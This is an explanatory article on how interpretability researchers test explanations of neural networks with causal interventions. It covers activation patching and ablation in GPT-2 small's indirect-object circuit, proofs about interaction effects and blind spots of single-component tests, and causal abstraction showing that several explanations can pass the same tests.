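# Validating interpretability explanations with causal tests

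## How interventions are used to check explanations of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not specify what the network learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. An account of what the network learned is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers usually test with an intervention. They set an internal quantity to a chosen value during a run, let the rest of the network finish computing, and compare the output with the predicted one.

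Most of these experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer adds its output to these numbers. Attention heads move information between positions, and each head gives more weight to ("attends to") some earlier tokens than others. MLP layers transform the numbers at each position separately. Finally, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next and converts these scores into probabilities. The activations of any part of the network are the numbers it computes on a given input. A component is any part that researchers can intervene on: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations.

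### What an explanation can claim

The most modest claim is about where in the network a computation happens. For example, one well-known hypothesis is that factual recall, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", happens in the early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. A circuit claim also specifies a subset of components and the connections, or edges, that carry one component's output to another's input. In early work, these components were features, meaning interpretable directions in activation space. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces how later work came to use whole attention heads and layers instead.

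Other explanations describe what a component stores. A post by the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that one hidden unit stores the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 3, 5, the network outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, the unit should store 9. If a researcher copies the unit's activation from the second run into the first, the output should become 9 + 5 = 14. Researchers call this test an interchange intervention. If the outputs match the predictions across many such swaps, that is evidence that the network uses the unit to store the sum of the first two numbers.

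An explanation can also be a description in words, for instance that a certain feature stands for city names. Researchers commonly check such a description by testing whether it predicts when the feature is active on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this check does not show whether the feature has any causal role in the output.

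### Why researchers intervene instead of only observing

An easier way to study a network is to record its activations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact from them. But a network can contain information that none of its later computation uses. Huang and Chang (2025) showed this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer has a separate list of activations for each patch of the image. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from a patch containing a shape, yet replacing that patch's activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate on the same kind of patch, but the replacement changed the answer from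 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. The pattern held over 20 pairs of images.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that deleting features used by both a probe and the model changed the model's output substantially more often than deleting the same number of features used only by the probe. An activation can also correlate with a behaviour because something earlier in the network causes both.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to interventions. The Stanford AI Lab post describes deep learning models as closed, deterministic systems in which the causal relationships between all components are known. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing one activation and keeping everything before it identical, whereas a clinical trial cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. The researcher can also repeat the comparison for any component.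 *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the term "intervention standard" for the rule that a diagram of the path from input to output remains a hypothesis until someone has tested it this way. The paper also objects that this work does not scale well.

### A patching experiment on one sentence

The most studied example is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small does this task. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task is to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

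The measure of success was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. A component that raises both logits equally, such as one that only detects that a name should come next, does not change the logit difference.

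Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses a version of this method.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, the sentence above, and store the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one name: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for". The right answer is now "John". Keep measuring "Mary" minus "John", which should come out negative.
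3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen head with its stored clean value. Let everything after that head recompute.
4. Record the new logit difference, then repeat for each of the other heads.

To compare heads, researchers rescale the result:

patch score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in that run. Suppose the clean run gives +4 and the corrupted run −4. If patching a head brings the corrupted run to −2, its score is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25, so the patch restored a quarter of the lost difference. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. Scores can fall outside that range because an intervention may overshoot the clean behaviour or push the output the wrong way (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). A patch that ended at −5, for example, would score −0.125.

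Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch can raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model. They advise looking at the two logits separately. In the example, a patch that removed any preference between the two names would bring the difference from −4 to 0 and score 0.5 without restoring anything.

The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Replacing "John" with "Mary" in the last clause changes which name is the indirect object, but both sentences still contain a repeated name. A head that only detects whether a name is repeated could give the same output on both, and would then score zero. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones would remove the repetition and allow patching to detect the head.

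### Restoring a corrupted run and damaging a clean one

The experiment above copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising instead copies corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether they are necessary to maintain it.

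Two toy circuits show how denoising and noising differ. In the first, component C produces the right output only when both A and B carry the right signal. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks it. In the second, C needs the right signal from only one of the two. Denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A has no effect, because B still carries the signal. A researcher who ran only one of the experiments would miss A's role in one of the circuits.

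A component can also pass the sufficiency test when the model needs other components to produce the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an early head copies "Nobel" forward to the next position, and a later neuron recognises the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its stored clean activation already reflects the head's clean output. Noising the head shows that it was needed too.

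### An ablation experiment and the published circuit

Ablation removes the information a component carries, usually from a clean run. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, a value with no special role in the network, and Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. Mean ablation substitutes the average activation over a set of reference inputs, which removes the information that varies across those inputs and keeps what they share. Resample ablation substitutes the activation from another input, which is the same as noising. Another technique adds random noise to the input itself, which produces a corrupted run without a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda give tentative evidence that this noise disrupts the model's normal processing, and they recommend swapping words in the prompt instead.

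Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to test a whole circuit at once:

1. Write prompts from the same templates with three different names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so no single answer is right.
2. Average each head's output at each token position over these prompts, one template at a time.
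3. Run the model on an ordinary IOI sentence, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The heads inside the circuit compute on whatever now reaches them.
4. Record the logit difference, average it over many sentences, and compare it with that of the untouched model.

The reference prompts keep the grammar of the originals but lack a repeated name. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over IOI sentences, the averages would have retained the information that a name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to compute.

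The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes and makes up 1.1% of all head–token position pairs. In the proposed explanation, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

| Class of heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copy information about the subject's name to the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate Token | Signal, at the subject's second occurrence, that the name has appeared before |
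| Induction | Give the same signal by a different route, using the output of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name Mover | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are knocked out |

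Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a component's effect only along chosen routes. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its value on a three-name prompt, and found that three heads in the late layers helped most. On average, these heads gave the indirect object an attention weight of 0.59. A separate check of their weights showed that they copy names in general. In over 95% of cases, the name a head attended to was among its five highest-scoring tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With ordinary patching, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three Name Movers, but three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. They patched one head at a time, averaged over 500 prompts and measured logit difference.

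### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit using F(C), the average logit difference on IOI sentences when they ablate every head outside a circuit C. For the full model M, F(M) = 3.56.

Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's logit difference, F(C), is to the full model's, F(M), so the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, with the circuit alone reaching a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the model's. Miller and colleagues later found that this percentage is highly sensitive to the ablation settings.

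A small gap does not guarantee that a circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model ran two identical circuits side by side and needed only one, either would look perfectly faithful alone. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under further damage. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from both should leave similar performance:

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small for every K ⊆ C

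A circuit this size has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they chose subsets at random or removed one class of heads at a time. But when they searched for the worst subsets one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference.

Minimality guards against padding. Each component v in the circuit should make a real difference in at least one setting:

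|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| should be large for some K ⊆ C ∖ {v}

Every head in the circuit passed, though the weakest changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference. A comparison with a simpler circuit raises more doubt about faithfulness as a measure. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers, and it differed from the model by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Only the completeness tests gave a reason to prefer the larger circuit, but the two did about equally badly under the worst-case search.

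### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Researchers often treat the results of interventions as the ground truth for scoring an explanation. "Ground truth" can mean the measured effect of a stated intervention, the mechanism a model uses on ordinary inputs, or the truth of the explanation. The experiment directly provides only the measured effect.

The effect of an intervention is well defined so long as the researcher states the conditions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) expresses it as the average of a score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. For example, a researcher might claim that mean-ablating every head outside a circuit lowers the average logit difference on a set of sentences from 3.56 to about 3.10. The uncertainty in such a claim is statistical, and more samples reduce it.

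An intervention changes how a model runs, so its effect does not by itself show which mechanism the model uses on ordinary inputs. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The 5% is a correct measurement of the knockout's effect, but a poor guide to how much the Name Movers contribute when the model is intact. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for experiments on refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. If changing an activation changes refusals, that supports the claim that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism.

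Inferring a mechanism from an intervention's effect requires assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list three for patching: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. None of the ten interpretability papers they reviewed had a section devoted to such assumptions. They picked the papers by hand, so this is weak evidence of how common the omission is across the field.

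Whether the explanation is true depends on everything it asserts, including the roles in the table above. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not established how the Induction Heads produce their signal. They also left the MLP layers out of the account, even though the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed. They then tested a prediction that they had not measured by ablation. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not itself the cause. This is decent evidence for the duplicate-detection part of the explanation, although,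 as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone could have come up with these sentences without knowing the circuit.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) note in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that other researchers have since used the published circuit as a reference for evaluating automated methods of finding circuits. A method that recovers the same 26 heads agrees with Wang and colleagues' analysis, but that agreement is evidence about GPT-2 small's mechanism only to the extent that the original analysis was right.

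## Proofs about what changing one component at a time can show

Most patching and ablation experiments change one component per run. The measured effect generally depends on what the other components are doing during that run, but researchers rank components or assemble a circuit as if the effect belonged to the changed component alone. Several recent proofs show how large this dependence can be and which mechanisms a set of single-component experiments can never distinguish.

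### Gates and products

The two toy circuits described earlier are an AND gate, which needs the right signal from both of its inputs, and an OR gate, which needs it from only one. When researchers change one input at a time, noising misses the inputs to the OR gate and denoising misses the inputs to the AND gate.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for circuits made of AND gates, OR gates and adders, where an adder sums its inputs. For simplicity, the proof assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. Noising and denoising both recover every input to the adders. Noising also recovers every input to the AND gates but misses some inputs to the OR gates, while denoising does the reverse. Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss some inputs to OR gates.

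Components can also multiply each other's contributions. Take the formula y = a + b + 2ab, with both components on at a = b = 1:

| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a lowers y by 3 when b is on, but only by 1 when b is off. The same holds for b. The effects of the two single removals add up to 6, although y starts at only 4, because each removal eliminates the product term and the sum counts it twice. Restoring each component alone from the bottom row raises y by 1, and the total of 2 omits the product term.

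### Natural indirect effects and interaction effects

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse patching with causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the switch from the corrupted to the clean input, and the intermediate variable is one component's activation. Write Y(m, r) for the output when m gives the state of the component and r the state of everything that bypasses it, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Later layers recompute from whatever reaches them. Then:

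noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

interaction effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

The noising effect is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect, and the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect. Subtracting one from the other gives their first result:

natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction effect

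For a in the product example, this is 3 = 1 + 2. For one input of an AND gate it is 1 = 0 + 1, and for one input of an OR gate it is 0 = 1 − 1. A positive interaction means that the rest of the clean model amplifies the component's effect, and a negative one means that the rest of the model dampens it. In a transformer, the residual stream gives every component a bypass by carrying information around it to later layers. Those layers combine this information with the component's output in ways that are not purely additive.

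The size of the interaction has an upper bound:

|interaction effect| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the bypass) × (maximum curvature)

The two changes are distances between clean and corrupted activations. Curvature measures how far the function from the residual stream to the output departs from linear over the region spanned by the four runs. In the product example, the interaction is exactly 2 × (change in a) × (change in b). If a fell to 0.5 instead of 0, the interaction would be 1, and if both components fell to 0.5, it would be 0.5.

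The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass is the same on both inputs. It is also zero if the effects of changing the component and changing the bypass add up, as they do when the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant) over that region. When the interaction is zero, noising and denoising give the same result.

Measurements on three small language models are consistent with this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads by noising and by denoising, then computed the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 when they are identical. The correlation was 0.989 for a subject–verb agreement task in which the two prompts differ in one word, singular in one and plural in the other. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names.

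However, choosing similar prompts to keep interactions small can hide components that contribute almost entirely through interactions, such as the four Induction Heads. With swapped names, noising would leave all four out of the top 26, even though one of them ranks second with the three-name prompts.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found very small interactions in transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from short programs. They warn that benchmarks based on such models probably do not reproduce the interactions in trained transformers.

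### Interactions in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is a useful test because Wang and colleagues had already assigned roles to its heads, partly by knocking out whole groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of ordinary and three-name prompts. The table gives some heads' average effects on the logit difference, with ranks in brackets. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

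| Head | Role in the published circuit | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.48 (4) | +0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.00 (63) | +0.54 (5) | +0.54 |
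| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

Neither ranking recovers the published circuit. Keeping the top 26 heads by noising would discard Name Mover 9.6, which ranks third from last. Keeping the top 26 by denoising would discard eight of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads. These heads supply a signal that other heads use, and restoring one of them in a prompt without a repeated name has almost no effect by itself.

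The sign of an interaction is informative, but it does not show which other heads are involved. The Induction Heads and the Negative Name Movers both have positive interactions with the rest of the model. Removing the S-Inhibition Heads makes the Induction Heads less useful, as in an AND gate. It also makes the Negative Name Movers less harmful. For example, removing S-Inhibition Head 8.6 reduces the damage from Negative Name Mover 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62. A negative interaction also does not show that a head is a backup for the Name Movers. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers have negative interactions, but their effects are about the same whether or not the Name Movers are present.

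Groups of components need further terms. If a researcher noises every component in a set C, the total effect is:

effect of C = sum of the single noising effects + one correction for each subset of two or more components

The product example has only one correction, 4 = 3 + 3 − 2. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million, and single-component measurements determine none of them.

The corrections can reverse a conclusion. Ablating the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated too. As a result, ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Whether those 118 heads help with the task therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact.

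### Mechanisms that fit every single-component result

Different mechanisms can produce identical measurements. Suppose a and b both have a clean value of 1. The formulas y = a + b + 2ab and y = 3a + 3b − 2 both reduce to 3a + 1 when only a changes, and to 3b + 1 when only b changes. Changing one component at a time therefore can't distinguish them, whatever replacement values are used, even though only the first formula contains a product of a and b. Setting both components to 0 does distinguish them, because the first formula then gives 0 and the second gives −2.

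The difference between the two formulas is 2(a − 1)(b − 1), which is zero whenever either component has its clean value. Kadu and colleagues call the set of all differences that an experiment cannot detect its "blind space". The blind space depends on which hypotheses a researcher considers, such as all polynomials up to degree 3, and on which internal states the experiment reaches. It does not depend on the measured outputs, so a researcher can work it out before looking at them.

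In the example above, a and b were independent. In a network, changing an earlier component usually changes a later one. Suppose A feeds B through an affine connection, b = ma + c, and the clean value of a is a0. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes and the pair stays on the line b = ma + c. When the researcher patches B, A keeps its clean value, so a = a0. Kadu and colleagues prove that every polynomial that single-site patching cannot detect is a multiple of:

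(a − a0)(b − ma − c)

The first bracket is zero when only B is patched, and the second is zero when only A is patched, so adding any multiple of this term to a hypothesis does not change any of its single-site predictions.

The same reasoning gives a count for more components. A cubic polynomial in k variables has (k + 3)(k + 2)(k + 1)/6 coefficients. Patching one component moves the network along a straight line, on which a cubic has only four coefficients. That gives 4k constraints for k lines, but all the lines pass through the clean state, which makes k − 1 of the constraints redundant. The remaining 3k + 1 fall further behind as k grows:

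| Components | Coefficients | Independent constraints | Undetermined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

These percentages describe the dimensions of a class of hypotheses, not the probability that a real mechanism escapes detection. They hold only for affine connections. If A's signal passes through a normalisation step on its way to B, single-site patching misses only polynomials of degree 5 or higher. If the signal passes through a softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights), it misses none. These results concern idealised connections between two components, each summarised by one number.

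To see how far this applies to trained networks, Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each patching the outputs of two attention layers. Single-site patching always had some sensitivity to every cubic hypothesis, because B's recomputed values scattered around the fitted line.

The evidence was often weak, however. For each run, Kadu and colleagues estimated the blind term from the recorded activations and averaged its squared size over the states each experiment reached. In 171 of the 185 runs, this average was more than ten times larger when they patched both layers at once than when they patched one at a time. In 180 runs, the advantage of joint patching was greater for this term than for 95% of randomly chosen terms. The runs share prompts and tasks, and the researchers chose the analysis after inspecting the data, so the counts are not estimates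 for language models in general. They also measure only how visible such an interaction would be if the models contained one.

### A four-point test on one connection

Kadu and colleagues therefore tested for an interaction directly. Let u be a replacement output for A and v a replacement output for B. Their four-point test computes:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, clean) − Y(clean, v) + Y(clean, clean)

If T is zero, B's measured effect is the same after A changes. Ordinary patching gives only the last two terms of T, because the first two require holding B's output at a chosen value, and patching A alone lets B recompute. For the two formulas above, using zero as the replacement value for both components gives T = 0 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 2 for the formula with the product and T = −2 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 0 for the other, so the test distinguishes the two formulas.

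They applied it to the connections from four S-Inhibition Heads to three Name Movers in the IOI circuit. After screening, 31 runs on three prompts remained, each with 256 joint replacements. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition Head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size (as a root mean square over the replacements). This supports reusing single-head measurements on these connections, although individual replacements could matter more, with the largest change within a run typically 17.4%.

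A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates met both criteria for a small effect in all eight templates. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory, because they had chosen the limits for a small effect after seeing the first results and because their planned comparison with heads that have no known role in IOI was inconclusive. Most of the effects in those control heads were too close to numerical noise to measure reliably.

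According to Wang and colleagues, S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, and therefore what they write. The four-point test excludes this route because it fixes what the Name Mover writes. It shows only that the two outputs combine almost additively once they are fixed. This is compatible with the large interaction for head 8.6 in the earlier table, since the later heads were free to respond in that experiment.

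Fitting a model to single-site data could not replace running the missing interventions. Kadu and colleagues fitted cubic polynomials to the single-site results and used them to predict T. The median error was 7.45 logits, whereas predicting zero gave an error of 0.010.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree without an interaction

Even when components combine additively, patching and ablation can give different verdicts on the same component. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model that chooses between two answers according to the sign of a score. The proof has three conditions:

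- Each component adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, with a strength α that depends on the input.
- The score is a linear function of the residual stream, plus a constant. A component's contribution is therefore βα, where β is a fixed weight.
- Removing one component leaves the rest of the computation unchanged.

Ablation here means editing the model's weights to delete the component's contribution, which has the same effect as setting α to zero. Patching copies the component's strength from a donor input into the run on a receiver input. The changes in the receiver's score are then:

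patching: β × (α on the donor − α on the receiver)

ablation: −β × (α on the receiver)

Whether a patch is sufficient to flip the answer depends on the contrast between the two inputs, but the component's necessity for the original answer depends only on its strength on the receiver. Neither quantity limits the other.

For example, suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to the score on the receiver and +1 on the donor, and nothing else contributes. The scores are −1 and +2, so the two inputs get different answers. Patching either component into the receiver gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either one in the receiver gives −0.5, which does not. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the answer when patched, though neither is necessary to keep it when ablated.

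The score in this example is a plain sum, so every interaction effect is zero. The results of ablation and patching differ because ablation inserts 0 and patching inserts +1. If the donor's strength were 0, the two interventions would be identical. Resample ablation with the donor's activation is also identical to the patch, so the theorem applies only to ablation that removes a component's contribution entirely.

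Khemais found a similar split in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Patching the output of one MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but the model still answered 57% of inputs correctly after an edit to the weights that produce that output. This illustrates the theorem but doesn't meet its conditions exactly, because later layers can respond to the edit.

The third condition is the most likely to fail in a transformer. Removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, which changes that MLP's output. Khemais derives a formula for the resulting error and shows that the error is zero when only the MLP is ablated. Across 39 combinations of ablated components in five small networks, the additive model predicted less accurately when measured interactions were larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that had separated good predictions from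 bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed when Khemais applied it to all 39.

### What joint interventions repair and what they cost

The simplest fix is to run both noising and denoising. Chen and colleagues propose comparing the circuits that the two methods find. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, connections that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and connections that both find belong to adders. This multiplies the computation needed for the search by a constant, whatever the size of the model. The two searches must be equally strict, or some inputs to adders will be misclassified.

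Running both ablation and restoration experiments does not help if each run changes only one component. Suppose the output is on when at least two of three components are on. Ablating one component when all three are on leaves the output on, and restoring one when all three are off leaves the output off. Each component therefore scores zero in both experiments, even though ablating any two would switch the output off.

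Joint interventions can detect such a mechanism. For a single pair of components, the four-point test needs only two extra runs for each pair of replacement values. Trying every combination of four values per component is enough to determine every coefficient of a cubic polynomial, but this takes 16 runs for two components, 1,024 for five, and about 4.5 quadrillion for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

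Even if each of those heads can only be switched on or off, there are about 67 million combinations per prompt. Testing the heads in pairs requires only 325 combinations, but does not measure interactions among three or more heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for all interactions, and that this search is intractable for the models researchers care about most.

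They suggest grouping components with similar functions to reduce the search. The seven classes of heads in the IOI circuit, for instance, have only 128 on/off combinations. But a researcher has to know the groups in advance, and switching a whole class at once cannot reveal interactions between the heads inside it.

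## Proofs that different explanations can pass the same causal tests

Even if researchers could run every joint intervention, more than one explanation might fit the results. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Whether explanations of a network are identifiable depends on what counts as passing a causal test, which the theory of causal abstraction defines exactly.

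### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A causal abstraction is a simple algorithm that matches a network's internal computation as well as its outputs. A researcher proposes one by specifying the algorithm and a map from each of its variables to some of the network's activations. In the adding network from the Stanford AI Lab post, the map links the sum of the first two numbers to one hidden unit.

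To test the map, the researcher makes the same interchange intervention in the algorithm and in the network. Both run on a base input, but with the variable set to the value it has on a source input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs on which the two outputs then agree. If they agree on every pair for every variable, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network under that map, at least for swaps of this kind.

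A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still fall short of 100%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a tiny network that computes "p and q", where each input is 0 or 1:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8 (a positive number means "true")

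Suppose a researcher proposes that h1 stores p. With the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1, changing p to 1 makes the algorithm answer "true". In the network, h1 takes its source value of 0.60 while h2 keeps its base value of 0.94, so the output is −0.26, or "false". The algorithm and the network agree on the other 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so this incorrect map has an IIA of 94%.

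### How distributed alignment search learns the map

The map fails because the network stores p along a direction that mixes the two units. Rotating the coordinates by 20 degrees separates the inputs again:

y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 = p

y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2 = q

Swapping y1 instead of h1 in the example gives y1 = y2 = 1. Rotating back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or "true". With this map all 16 pairs agree.

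Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. Its intervention is:

new activation = R⁻¹ [ P R h(source) + (I − P) R h(base) ]

Here R is the rotation, P keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and I − P does the reverse. For each sampled pair, DAS compares the network's output after the swap with the algorithm's output, then adjusts R to reduce the error while keeping the network's weights fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates in advance.

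Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network that receives two pairs of objects and returns true if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that computes the two equalities separately reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. These scores come from the data used to learn the rotation.

Their second experiment showed that a perfect score does not always establish what a variable represents. They fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs in a single word. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for a variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split the same coordinates into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of 98%. The perfect score was therefore compatible with a network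 that stores both words at that layer and computes their relation later.

### Checking every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. A typical network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained each to compute a logical function such as XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

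They searched in two ways. Starting from circuits, they tried deleting every possible set of neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then listed every way to read the remaining neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. Starting from algorithms, they wrote out logical formulas for the task and looked for neurons that matched each formula's intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%.

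In one XOR network, they found 85 circuits with zero error. Each had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They tested only two algorithms on this network, and both passed, with 159 different mappings between them. The averages for networks trained on a single function were:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Zero-error circuits per network | 52.3 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 |
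| Algorithms with perfect IIA per network | 2.7 |
| Mappings per algorithm | 2.84 |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions. Among the networks with at least one valid explanation, fewer than 2% had only one algorithm mapping, and none had only one circuit interpretation.

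Many of the interpretations arise because researchers are free to choose the cutoff between "off" and "on". In one XOR network, a neuron's activation was highest when both inputs were 0, lower when one was 1, and lowest when both were 1. The neuron computes "not both" with a cutoff at −0.003 and "neither" with a cutoff at 0.321. Both readings fit the activations, and each can be part of a complete explanation if the later neurons also have suitable readings.

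Preferring the sparsest circuit can still leave many explanations. In the same network, one of the 12 sparsest circuits had 24 valid interpretations by itself. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. "Simplest" is also ambiguous. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and point out that different measures can rank explanations differently.

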